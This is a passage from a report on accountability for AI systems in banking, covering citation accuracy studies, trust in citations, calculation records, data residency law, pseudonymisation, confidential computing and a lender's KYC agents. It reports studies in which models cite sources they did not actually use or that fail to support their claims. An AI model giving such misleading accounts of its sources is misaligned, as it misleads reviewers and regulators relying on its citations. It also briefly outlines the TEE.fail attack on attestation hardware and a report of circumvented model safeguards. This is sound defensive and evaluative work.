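The checker makes mistakes too. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic scorers, found no clear difference between trained checkers and simple measures of word overlap and similarity on familiar kinds of data. A bank should therefore test a checker on a few hundred of its own hand-marked sentences before relying on it. Even a perfect checker would accept a statement from a withdrawn policy, because it checks only whether the statement agrees with its source.

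A bank can combine these methods. It could choose the evidence before the model writes and give the model only that evidence, as in a design from *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, which concerns questions about hospital notes. It could then run a checker on the result.

### Measuring an answer's citations

Researchers usually score citations with two measures:

**citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support**

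**citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations**

Low recall means that the answer contains statements the reader can't verify from its citations. Low precision means that the reader will waste time on citations that don't help. A regulated organisation needs a third measure:

**current share = citations to versions in force ÷ all citations**

Suppose the bank's date filter has failed, and on 3 December 2026 the system gives the Dublin employee an answer with five statements and six citations. All five statements need support. A citation counts towards precision if it supports at least part of its statement.

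| Statement | Citation | Supports it? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company must have traded for 24 months | A: lending policy, version 3 | Yes | No |
| 2. It must supply two years of accounts | B: lending policy, version 3 | Yes | No |
| 3. Two officers must approve the loan, one from outside the branch | C: approval rules, version 6 (two officers) | Yes, in part | Yes |
| | D: approval rules, version 6 (outside the branch) | Yes, in part | Yes |
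| 4. The bank accepts machinery as security | E: security guide, version 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The customer must hear within ten working days | F: service standards, version 4 (complaints only) | No | Yes |

Statements 1 to 4 have full support, so recall is 4/5, or 80 percent. Five citations support their statements, so precision is 5/6, or 83 percent. Four citations are to versions in force, so the current share is 4/6, or 67 percent.

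If the bank replaced citation F with the right passage, recall and precision would both rise to 100 percent, but the employee would still turn away a company that has traded for 15 months, although version 4 of the policy allows the loan. Documents in force fully support only two of the five statements.

The measures also treat all statements alike, whereas the employee cares mainly about statement 1. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the book's title and the fact that it is a novel, but none for the length of the coma. Such citations can raise precision without helping the person who asked. A system can also raise precision by citing only its safest statements, or raise recall by citing every passage for every statement,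 so the bank should look at both figures together.

### What tests found in 2024 and 2025

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of professional tools. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly beforehand, and scored the answers by hand. They called an answer "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and "incomplete" if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority for it.

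| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools retrieved documents from professional legal databases, and all three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave weren't significantly more trustworthy. The companies have since changed their products, so these rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge.

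LexisNexis had advertised linked legal citations that were "hallucination-free". This was true of the Wilgarten answer only in the narrow sense that the link led to a real case. Magesh and colleagues consider errors linked to real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the case and understand it to notice anything wrong.

Medical answers had similar problems. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, an automated checking system, and used it to test seven models on 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least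 one. Doctors' independent assessments were consistent with the automated results.

Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that bad citations are concentrated in some answers. If each statement had an independent 30 percent chance of lacking support, only 17 percent of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of all answers were fully supported. Unless most answers were very short, some must have been much worse than others. A reviewer who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

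Neither test examined whether the models had used the sources they cited. Wallat and colleagues did, with Command R+, a 2024 model that its developer had trained to answer from documents. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically a few words such as "Emperor penguin".
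3. They pasted the phrase onto the end of a different document, where it had no relevant context.
4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the doctored document for that phrase.

For a bank, this would be like adding the words "12 months" to the end of the holiday policy and seeing whether the system cites that policy for the lending rule. In cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random one, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it before, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

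Wallat and colleagues interpret this as post-rationalisation, in which the model produces an answer first and then finds a document that supports it. The experiment is good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, since the model might have used the right passage and then cited the wrong one. The experiment also covers only one model, so 57 percent isn't a general rate for AI systems.

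Their definition of a faithful citation suggests a test that a bank can run more easily. If the model relies on a passage, changing the passage should change the answer or the evidence cited for it. The bank can change the minimum to 13 months in a test copy of its policy and ask the question again. If the system still answers 12 and cites the altered section, it isn't using the passage it cites. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) also uses changes to a model's input, but to train software that selects legal passages.

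### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models usually cite real and relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right subject. Depending on the model, the cited page supported the facts in 39 to 77 percent of citations. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, although only one of its 2,159 links failed.

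The researchers also varied how many tool calls an agent could make before writing. More searching made the citations less accurate:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model confuses facts from different pages when it has to combine too many. This should matter more to a bank whose agent compiles a credit report from 100 documents than to one whose staff ask short questions about a policy.

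The scores may be somewhat too harsh. A language model did the scoring and counted uncertain cases as failures, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it. The software also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was never meant to support. But a reader would probably interpret the citation the same way, so these failures are still a problem for anyone checking the report.

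Citations in long reports can also mislead when several agents produce the report. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one agent plans the work, others write short research notes, and another writes the report from the plan and the notes. Each note numbers its own sources, so source 3 in one note may be a different document from source 3 in another. The writing agent can also copy a mistake from a note and cite the original document, which it may never have read. To find where the mistake arose, an investigator needs the plan and the notes as well as the passage identifiers in the log.

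There is much less evidence on companies' own documents. Onweller and colleagues tested only web pages and say that their results do not cover systems that cite internal collections. The closest substitute is *CiteVQA* (2026), which tested whether 20 models could answer questions about documents and point to the exact place that contained the evidence. It counted an answer as a success only if the location was also right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76.0 out of 100, and the best open model scored 22.5. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but did worse than the Gemini models once the location counted. Locating the evidence was markedly harder when a question involved several documents.

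None of these tests includes several near-identical versions of the same policy, which a bank's archive usually contains. The bank therefore has to measure citation accuracy on its own archive, for example by scoring 50 answers a month for citation recall, citation precision and the share of citations that point to the current version.

### Do citations make people too trusting?

Critics argue that citations raise trust more than accuracy, and two experiments support this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and received answers with no citations, one or five. They trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Citations that the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

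Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Reference links increased trust in AI search results by the same amount whether or not the links were valid.

This is probably because few people check the citations. Participants in the Ding experiment checked 9.77 percent of the answers that had them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time on every system, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. The rate is even lower in ordinary web search, where only 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Bank employees have more reason to check than people searching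 at home, but they are also busier.

Defenders reply that citations make checking easier for those who do it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. However, *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that participants in that experiment clicked on sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and that the researchers had chosen the sources for their quality. The sources' reputation may have influenced participants more than their contents did. A system that attaches a respectable source to a wrong answer might not have the same benefit.

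Citations are easier to check when they show the relevant paragraph. A reader given only a link to a 60-page policy still has to find it. Even among reviewers of academic papers, who check references as part of their job, 47.3 percent of 203 respondents in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said that verifying citations took substantial effort. For example, if finding the right paragraph takes five minutes, an employee who asks ten questions a day would need 50 minutes to check all the answers. If the paragraph appears beside each answer and takes 20 seconds to read, the employee would need just over three minutes.

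Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30 percent of which were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and others had a language model's explanation of the answer. Those with the paragraphs were faster than those with the whole article and about as accurate. Those with the explanation were also fast but accepted more wrong answers. For complicated questions, checking against the whole article may still be safest.

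Exact quotations help for the same reason. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that people generally took longer to verify a cited sentence the more its wording differed from the source. Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested that direct excerpts would make errors easier to spot.

Drawing attention to the evidence can mislead readers, though. *HoT* (2025) tested answers with the supporting facts highlighted and found that the highlights made people more likely to accept an answer. This is consistent with the earlier finding that physicians gave up correct diagnoses when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) proposes directing reviewers to the parts of a summary most likely to be wrong, which seems a better use of a busy reviewer's attention.

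On balance, a bank should show each cited passage, with its version and date, next to the statement that cites it, and shouldn't count citations alone as a control. Their value as a control depends on how many bad citations staff catch. The bank can measure this by planting some, as it would plant bad loan recommendations to test the people who review them.

### When a statement has no single source

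Some statements do not appear in any source passage. If an agent calculates that an applicant's repayments are 46 percent of income, no document contains that figure, and a citation to the payslip would support only the income used in the calculation.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, replace the citation with a record of the calculation. As the agent works, its tools write each step and result into a table. The agent then links each figure in its answer to the relevant cell, and the reader can hover over the figure to see the steps. For the loan applicant, the record might be:

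```
Claim:   "Repayments are 46% of income"
Step 1:  monthly income = 3200      (payslip, October 2026)
Step 2:  monthly repayments = 1472  (credit register, 3 December 2026)
Step 3:  1472 / 3200 = 0.46         (calculated by software)
```

Such a record also shows which group a percentage is based on. In an example from Law and colleagues, a chatbot reported that 31.3 percent of an online shop's mobile users in South Africa abandoned their purchases between the cart and the checkout. The steps show that 67.3 percent of all these users put something in the cart and 36 percent reached the checkout, so 31.3 percent is the difference. As a share of the users who put something in the cart, it would be 46.5 percent. Both figures are correct, but a manager might act differently on each.

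Law and colleagues tested the records in two experiments with 90 people each. In one, participants rated correct claims as more accurate when shown the records than when given no explanation. In the other, which included errors, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate when shown the records than when shown computer code or given no explanation. Both experiments measured ratings of website data, not decisions about loans.

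Summaries are harder to trace with citations. Suppose an agent reads 40 letters from the furniture maker's customers and writes that most are satisfied. Citing three happy letters would do little to show that most customers are satisfied. The bank needs a list of all 40 letters with the agent's classification of each, so that a reviewer can recount them and read a few. The list should also include any letters the agent couldn't open, because citations don't show what a summary left out.

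When an agent states that something doesn't exist, such as a rule on guarantees in a policy, it has no passage to cite. The useful record is the search itself, including the words the agent searched for, the documents and versions it covered, the date and the closest results. A reviewer can then see whether the agent searched the whole policy or only the first five passages.

Judgements need another kind of record. "The furniture maker's management is capable" doesn't follow from any one document, and two experienced analysts could disagree about it. The agent can cite the policy section on what to assess and the facts it considered, such as five years of profits and the loss of a major customer. The record should include facts that count against the judgement and name the analyst or officer who adopted it, because someone at the bank has to be able to defend it to the examiner.

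## Does accountability depend on where the system runs?

When an examiner asks a bank to defend an agent's recommendation, some of the evidence may be on another company's machines in another country. Banks often deal with this by asking for data residency, a commitment to store or process data within a given territory, but that commitment can cover less than it appears to.

Suppose the furniture maker's bank rents its credit agent's model from a US supplier, and the contract promises to store customer data in Ireland. On a busy afternoon, the supplier sends some requests to a data centre in Virginia, which processes them and stores nothing. An engineer in India logs in to fix a fault and can see the requests in memory. The supplier has kept its promise, because the promise was only about storage. The bank should have asked seven questions:

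1. Where does the supplier store the data?
2. Where does inference happen?
3. Who administers the machines?
4. Whose law can compel disclosure?
5. Who holds the logs?
6. Who can change or withdraw the model?
7. Can a supervisor inspect the system and its records?

Only the questions about storage and inference are about where the system runs. The others are about who has power over the system, so a supplier's answers to them can be unsatisfactory even if every machine is in Dublin.

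### Five ways to run a model

In a shared service, many customers send requests to a model on the supplier's machines. A large customer can often run the same model in its own cloud account. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service whose operator promises local control over data, staff and legal exposure, though companies use the term loosely. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so a bank can run the model on its own hardware. Small models can also run on an employee's laptop or phone.

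These are typical answers, and a contract can change many of them:

| Question | Shared service | Bank's cloud account | Sovereign cloud | Bank's own hardware | User's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | Region in the contract | Region the bank picks | Named territory | Bank's premises | The device |
| Inference | Any region with spare capacity, unless the contract limits it | Usually the same region | Named territory | Bank's premises | The device |
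| Administrator | Supplier | Cloud company and bank | Local operator | Bank | Bank or user |
| Law that can compel disclosure | Wherever the supplier is subject to the courts | Wherever the cloud company is | Local, and sometimes foreign | Wherever the bank is | Wherever the bank or user is |
| Logs | Supplier, with copies for the bank | Mostly the bank | Bank and operator | Bank | The device, until it uploads them |
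| Changing or withdrawing the model | Supplier | Supplier, within limits | Depends on the model | Bank | Bank or device maker |
| Inspection | Through the contract | Through the contract | Through the contract | Direct | Device by device |

Moving from the shared service to its own cloud account gives the bank a fixed region and better logs, but does much less to protect it from foreign law or the withdrawal of the model. Running the model on users' devices is the most local option, but in some ways the worst for accountability. If 3,000 employees run a model on their laptops, logs can go missing on any of those machines.

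### Does the law fix a territory?

Most rules on outsourcing and data let an organisation use a system abroad if it keeps control and can produce evidence.

Chapter V of the GDPR covers transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. A bank may send data to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Otherwise, it needs safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, or a narrow exception, such as explicit consent. Remote access can be a transfer even if no file is copied abroad, for example when a supplier's engineer in India can read data stored in Ireland.

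The contract clauses aren't enough by themselves. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company relying on them must check whether the law of the recipient's country undermines them. In the same ruling, the court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, because of US surveillance law. The Commission approved a new US arrangement in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

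Banks in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to withstand and recover from disruptions to their technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires contracts for technology services to name the regions or countries where the supplier will provide the service and process and store data. The supplier must give notice before changing these locations. The article doesn't specify which countries they should be.

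If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 adds "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank and its supervisor. They may also copy relevant documents on site. In a shared service, an inspector looking at one bank's data might see another's, so the parties may agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere or brings the work in-house.

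Under the US banking agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, a bank stays responsible for outsourced work throughout planning, supplier checks, contract negotiation, monitoring and the end of the relationship. The guidance suggests negotiating audit rights and considering which country's law governs a foreign supplier, but it doesn't require the work to run on machines in the US. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners adds that a bank may consider cross-border processing for each use of AI. Morrison Foerster reports that the bank may revisit that assessment when the model, provider, data or purpose changes, which for some AI services could be every few months.

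HIPAA requires a US hospital to have a business associate agreement before a supplier handles patient data on its behalf. This contract limits what the supplier may do with the data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same terms. The supplier must also open its relevant records to the US health department. HIPAA has no general ban on processing abroad, but the hospital should include the location in its risk analysis.

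India's central bank has a much stricter rule. Since 2018 it has required payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of an international payment. A company may process a payment abroad, but it must then delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. An AI system in Singapore could check an Indian payment for fraud, but if its supplier kept the request for 30 days to look for misuse, the payment company would be breaking the rule. The central bank enforced the rule by barring Mastercard from taking on new customers in India from July 2021 to June 2022.

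Even this rule has an accountability purpose, because the central bank said it needed unfettered supervisory access to the data. Storing the data in India makes that access easier to enforce, but it doesn't ensure that the log is complete. If a bank has deleted its records, an inspector can't review them, wherever they were stored.

### Can US authorities get data stored in Europe?

Microsoft challenged a US warrant for emails it had stored in Dublin. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court decided the case. The Court then found that the new law made the dispute moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

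The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018) requires a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to comply with a valid demand for data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A company that processes customers' prompts on its servers probably counts as such a provider. Choosing an Irish region therefore doesn't put the bank's prompts beyond a US court's reach, because the supplier still controls them.

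To get the contents of communications on European servers under the Act's warrant procedure, US officials must persuade a US court that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But the customer can't count on its supplier to resist such a demand. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath on 10 June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he added that this had never happened and that Microsoft could refuse only requests that were formally unfounded. The company would also need the US authorities' permission before telling the customer.

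A European supplier isn't necessarily safer. According to an article in Global Data Review (2019), a European provider's US subsidiary can receive a demand for any customer data under its control, including data that its foreign parent holds. A bank assessing a sovereign cloud should therefore ask who owns the operator and whether anyone at a US affiliate can retrieve the data.

A supplier may then face two incompatible duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although other grounds for the transfer may exist. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the EU, US and Chinese approaches to AI governance as fundamentally incompatible, and warn that governing a system properly in one country can create liability in another. Their description seems too strong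 for most of the rules above, which a bank can satisfy together by negotiating a careful contract. It fits this conflict better because a contract between a bank and its supplier cannot cancel a warrant.

European governments are trying to reduce their exposure. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of cloud sovereignty for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that US providers can't legally meet the Act's standards because of the US CLOUD Act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Heiber argues in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (2026) that excluding American firms would undermine the partnership that transatlantic security depends on. That view is unsurprising from a group that represents American business, but a government that excludes the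 largest suppliers does lose access to some of the best security teams.

The suppliers offer no convincing technical fix. Anthony (2026) reports in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* that a guide published in November graded seven of the largest cloud companies on control, and that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act. The US government is defending the law, and the secretary of state has told diplomats to explain it to their host governments by 19 December, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026).

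How much this matters depends on the data. A US prosecutor is unlikely to want a Dublin furniture maker's accounts, so the bank should probably worry more about missing logs. A law firm defending a client against that prosecutor has much more reason to care.

The supplier's machines normally decrypt a customer's text during inference, because a model needs readable text to answer questions about it. The supplier can therefore have something readable to disclose even when the stored files are encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. There are two main ways to limit what the supplier can see during inference.

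### Removing personal data before inference

The bank can replace names and other identifiers before a request leaves its own systems. A proxy, a program that every request to the model passes through, might make these changes:

```
Original:  Aoife Brennan of 14 Quay Road earns 3,200 euros a month
           and owns Brennan Furniture.
Sent:      [PERSON-1] of [ADDRESS-1] earns 3,200 euros a month
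           and owns [COMPANY-1].
```

The proxy keeps a table that links PERSON-1 to Aoife Brennan and puts the name back in the model's answer. Using the same token each time lets the model follow who did what. This is pseudonymisation, because someone with the table can reverse it. Deleting the name would be redaction, which is safer but makes a file about several people hard to understand.

The proxy will miss some identifiers. Suppose it catches 99 percent of names, its mistakes are independent, and a loan file contains 40 names. The chance that it catches them all is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 percent, so about a third of such files would leave the bank with at least one name still in them. A high detection rate may therefore not be good enough for long documents. The remaining facts can also identify someone, since a small town may have only one furniture maker that lost a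 major customer in May.

If the proxy works perfectly, is the text still personal data when the supplier receives it? The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and passed 1,104 of them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, and only the Board could link the codes to the commenters. The Board hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, and some complained.

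The Court rejected the argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify who wrote them by other means, such as checking the comments against other information. Means of identification don't count if they are illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour.

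The Board still lost on its duty to inform, because the comments were personal data for the Board when it collected them. It therefore had to inform the commenters of any recipients, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling in the Board's favour and sent the case back, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

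The tokenised loan file is clearly still personal data for the bank, because the bank has the table. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* makes the same point about any organisation that keeps the key. The supplier's position is less certain. The second condition is harder for an AI supplier to meet than it was for a few Deloitte staff with a set of comments, because a model with a search tool can compare the facts in a file with the public web in seconds.

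The supplier may not benefit from the judgment. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, a company that processes data on someone else's behalf must judge from that other party's perspective whether the data is personal. In one example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency as well. By the same reasoning, a supplier that runs a model on the bank's instructions handles personal data even if it sees only tokens, and the transfer rules in Chapter V still apply.

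In another of the draft's examples, a hospital sends patient excerpts without identifying details to an independent research institute, which judges from its own perspective whether the data is personal. The data could therefore fall outside the GDPR if the recipient decides for itself what to do with it, but not if the recipient follows the hospital's instructions. The EDPB reasons that organisations could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work. Lawyers at Covington call this position "striking" (*EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, Inside Privacy, 2026) because the Deloitte case was about sharing data with a processor, although the Court couldn't take that into account. They also point out that under the draft, a supplier's contractual promise not to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

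The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that information wouldn't count as personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person. EDPB and EDPS (2026) strongly urged legislators to reject the change. A leaked compromise proposal from member states then dropped it, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

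US health law is more mechanical. HIPAA no longer covers patient data if a hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. But the US health department agrees with the EDPB on a related point, treating a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate even if the company has no key.

Tokenising a file is still worthwhile because a stolen or subpoenaed request that contains "PERSON-1" does less harm than one that contains "Aoife Brennan". But the bank shouldn't use the tokens as a reason to skip the contract.

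### Confidential computing and remote attestation

The other technique leaves the text intact but hides it from the people who run the machine. In confidential computing, a processor encrypts a protected area of memory, so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it while the model is working. Remote attestation lets the bank check what is running in that area before it sends anything. In outline, it works like this:

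1. The supplier gives the bank the software that will handle its requests, or an independent reviewer's report on it, along with the software's hash.
2. A machine loads the software into protected memory, and the processor calculates the hash of what it loaded.
3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the protected memory.
4. The bank sends a new random number.
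5. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number, the public key and the version of its own internal software. It signs with a key that the chipmaker has certified.
6. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent and compares the hash with the approved one.
7. If everything matches, the bank encrypts its request with the public key. Only the software in the protected memory can decrypt it.

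The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. Large models also run on graphics processors, which need their own protected memory and attestation. Without these, the text would be exposed as soon as it reached the graphics processors.

If the hash covers the model as well as the software, the supplier can't replace either without the bank noticing. A supplier that can't decrypt requests can only hand over encrypted text in response to a US warrant. If someone changed the software to copy requests, the hash would change and the bank's system would refuse to connect, provided it checks the hash each time it connects.

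A matching attestation hash shows only that the machine loaded the expected software. If the approved version writes every prompt to a debugging file, attestation will still succeed and the prompts will leak, so someone competent has to have read the code. Attestation also cannot show that the model's answer is right or that the model worked from the current policy. It normally cannot show which country the machine is in either, so a bank with a strict localisation duty needs other evidence of the machine's location.

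The hardware can fail as well. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a home-made device costing under $1,000, fitted between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys, including keys used to sign attestation reports, so an attacker could forge a report for a machine that protected nothing. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a cloud company's technicians have, and chipmakers generally don't promise to resist physical attacks. The bank therefore still has to trust the operator's buildings and staff, and it now has to trust the chipmaker too, which will often be another US company.

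### When a supplier withdraws a model

Neither technique keeps a model available. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, three days after their release. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals on national security grounds, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Chow (2026) says in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

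Data residency wouldn't have helped, because the order concerned people's nationality. A US bank with all its data in Virginia lost the models along with everyone else. A customer with its own cloud account probably fared no better, since *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the shutdown as covering all customers. DORA's transition period wouldn't have helped either, because a supplier can't keep a contractual promise to continue a service its government has ordered it to stop.

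Few regulated organisations are likely to have relied heavily on models that were only three days old, so ordinary retirements probably cause more work. Suppose a supplier gives six months' notice that it will retire the model behind five of the bank's processes. If one team needs six weeks to retest each process with the replacement, retesting all five will take 30 weeks, but the notice period is only about 26. The bank can ask for longer notice, hire a second team or retest the riskiest process first, but it has to know in advance how long retesting takes.

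### Running the model in-house

A bank that downloads an open-weight model avoids much of this. Nobody can remotely withdraw its copy. The bank can store the model's hash with each decision and keep the model file for as long as it keeps the loan records. When the investigator examines the refused personal loan in March 2028, the bank can run the same model again, although small numerical differences may still alter the output. Examiners can test the system directly, without negotiating with a supplier over other customers' secrets.

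A bank that runs the system itself also takes on the supplier's work. Keeping one security specialist on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and a working week has about 40. Allowing for holidays and illness, the number is closer to five or six. A large bank already employs such people. Without a supplier's security team, a small bank would probably rely on an overworked administrator and a server that goes unpatched for months.

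The model that is easier to inspect may also be weaker. In the *CiteVQA* test, the best open model scored far below the best proprietary one. Other tasks may not have such a gap, but the bank should check before choosing the more inspectable model, because a complete record is of limited use to a borrower if the answers in it are wrong.

Suppliers can also offer certificates and reports from outside auditors, which save each customer from repeating the same checks. These are reasonable evidence about the supplier's data centres and staff, but they don't cover what the bank does with the service, such as giving the agent access to too many files.

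When a bank runs its own model, it also writes and stores the log, so no outsider has a separate record of what happened. If a supplier runs the model, an auditor can at least compare the log with the number of calls on the invoice. A bank that runs its own model should therefore be stricter about sending the latest hash of its log to an outside party, and should deny the people who maintain the model access to the log.

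The choice needn't be the same for every task. The furniture maker's bank could use a supplier's model to draft credit proposals, because analysts can do that work by hand if the model is unavailable, and its own model for a process that has to run every night. It could also keep an open-weight model as a fallback for the supplier's, and run both on the same 100 stored cases each month. If the fallback handles 90 acceptably and the ten failures all involve company groups with several subsidiaries, the bank knows which loans to give back to its analysts when the supplier's model becomes unavailable.

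## What happened when organisations put these controls into use?

Organisations rarely publish what their auditors find, so there are few detailed accounts of these controls in daily use. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) give the fullest one in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. They deployed agents at an unnamed lender to run identity checks, known as "know your customer" (KYC) checks, on applicants for a US consumer credit product.

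### From a review queue to a chain of agents

Before the lender introduced the agents, automated rules and human reviewers handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and wrote unstructured notes, so the lender could not always reconstruct its reasons for a refusal. This was a legal risk because US lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons.

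In the new process, an orchestrating agent runs several specialised agents in a fixed order. They check the identity document, fetch credit bureau data, work out whether the policy on bank transfers applies, and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. Each returns its result in a set format. The orchestrating agent combines the results into a recommendation to pass, refer or reject the applicant, with reasons. Human reviewers take the referred cases.

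Guda and colleagues set five conditions that every case should meet and describe four design patterns for meeting them. The patterns are the fixed sequence of agents, a controlled policy store, a mandatory case identifier on every tool call, and a proxy that removes personal data.

| Condition | What it requires | Pattern that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case identifier | Fixed sequence; mandatory identifier |
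| Least-privilege tool access | An agent can call only the tools that its role and workflow allow | Mandatory identifier, with a permission check at the same point |
| Current-policy grounding | Every step that depends on a policy uses the approved version in force | Policy store with human sign-off and a version check |
| Redaction before inference | The model receives no raw documents or personal data | Redaction proxy |
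| Reconstruction of the evidence | The case identifier is enough to recover the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind a decision | None of its own; it relies on the records the others leave |

Extraction software took only certain fields from each document, and the redaction proxy removed or tokenised the personal data in them. This left less room for planted instructions and kept identities from the model's supplier, though the supplier may still be handling personal data in law. But the agents couldn't settle cases that depended on information outside those fields, so a person had to.

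### How much faster was it?

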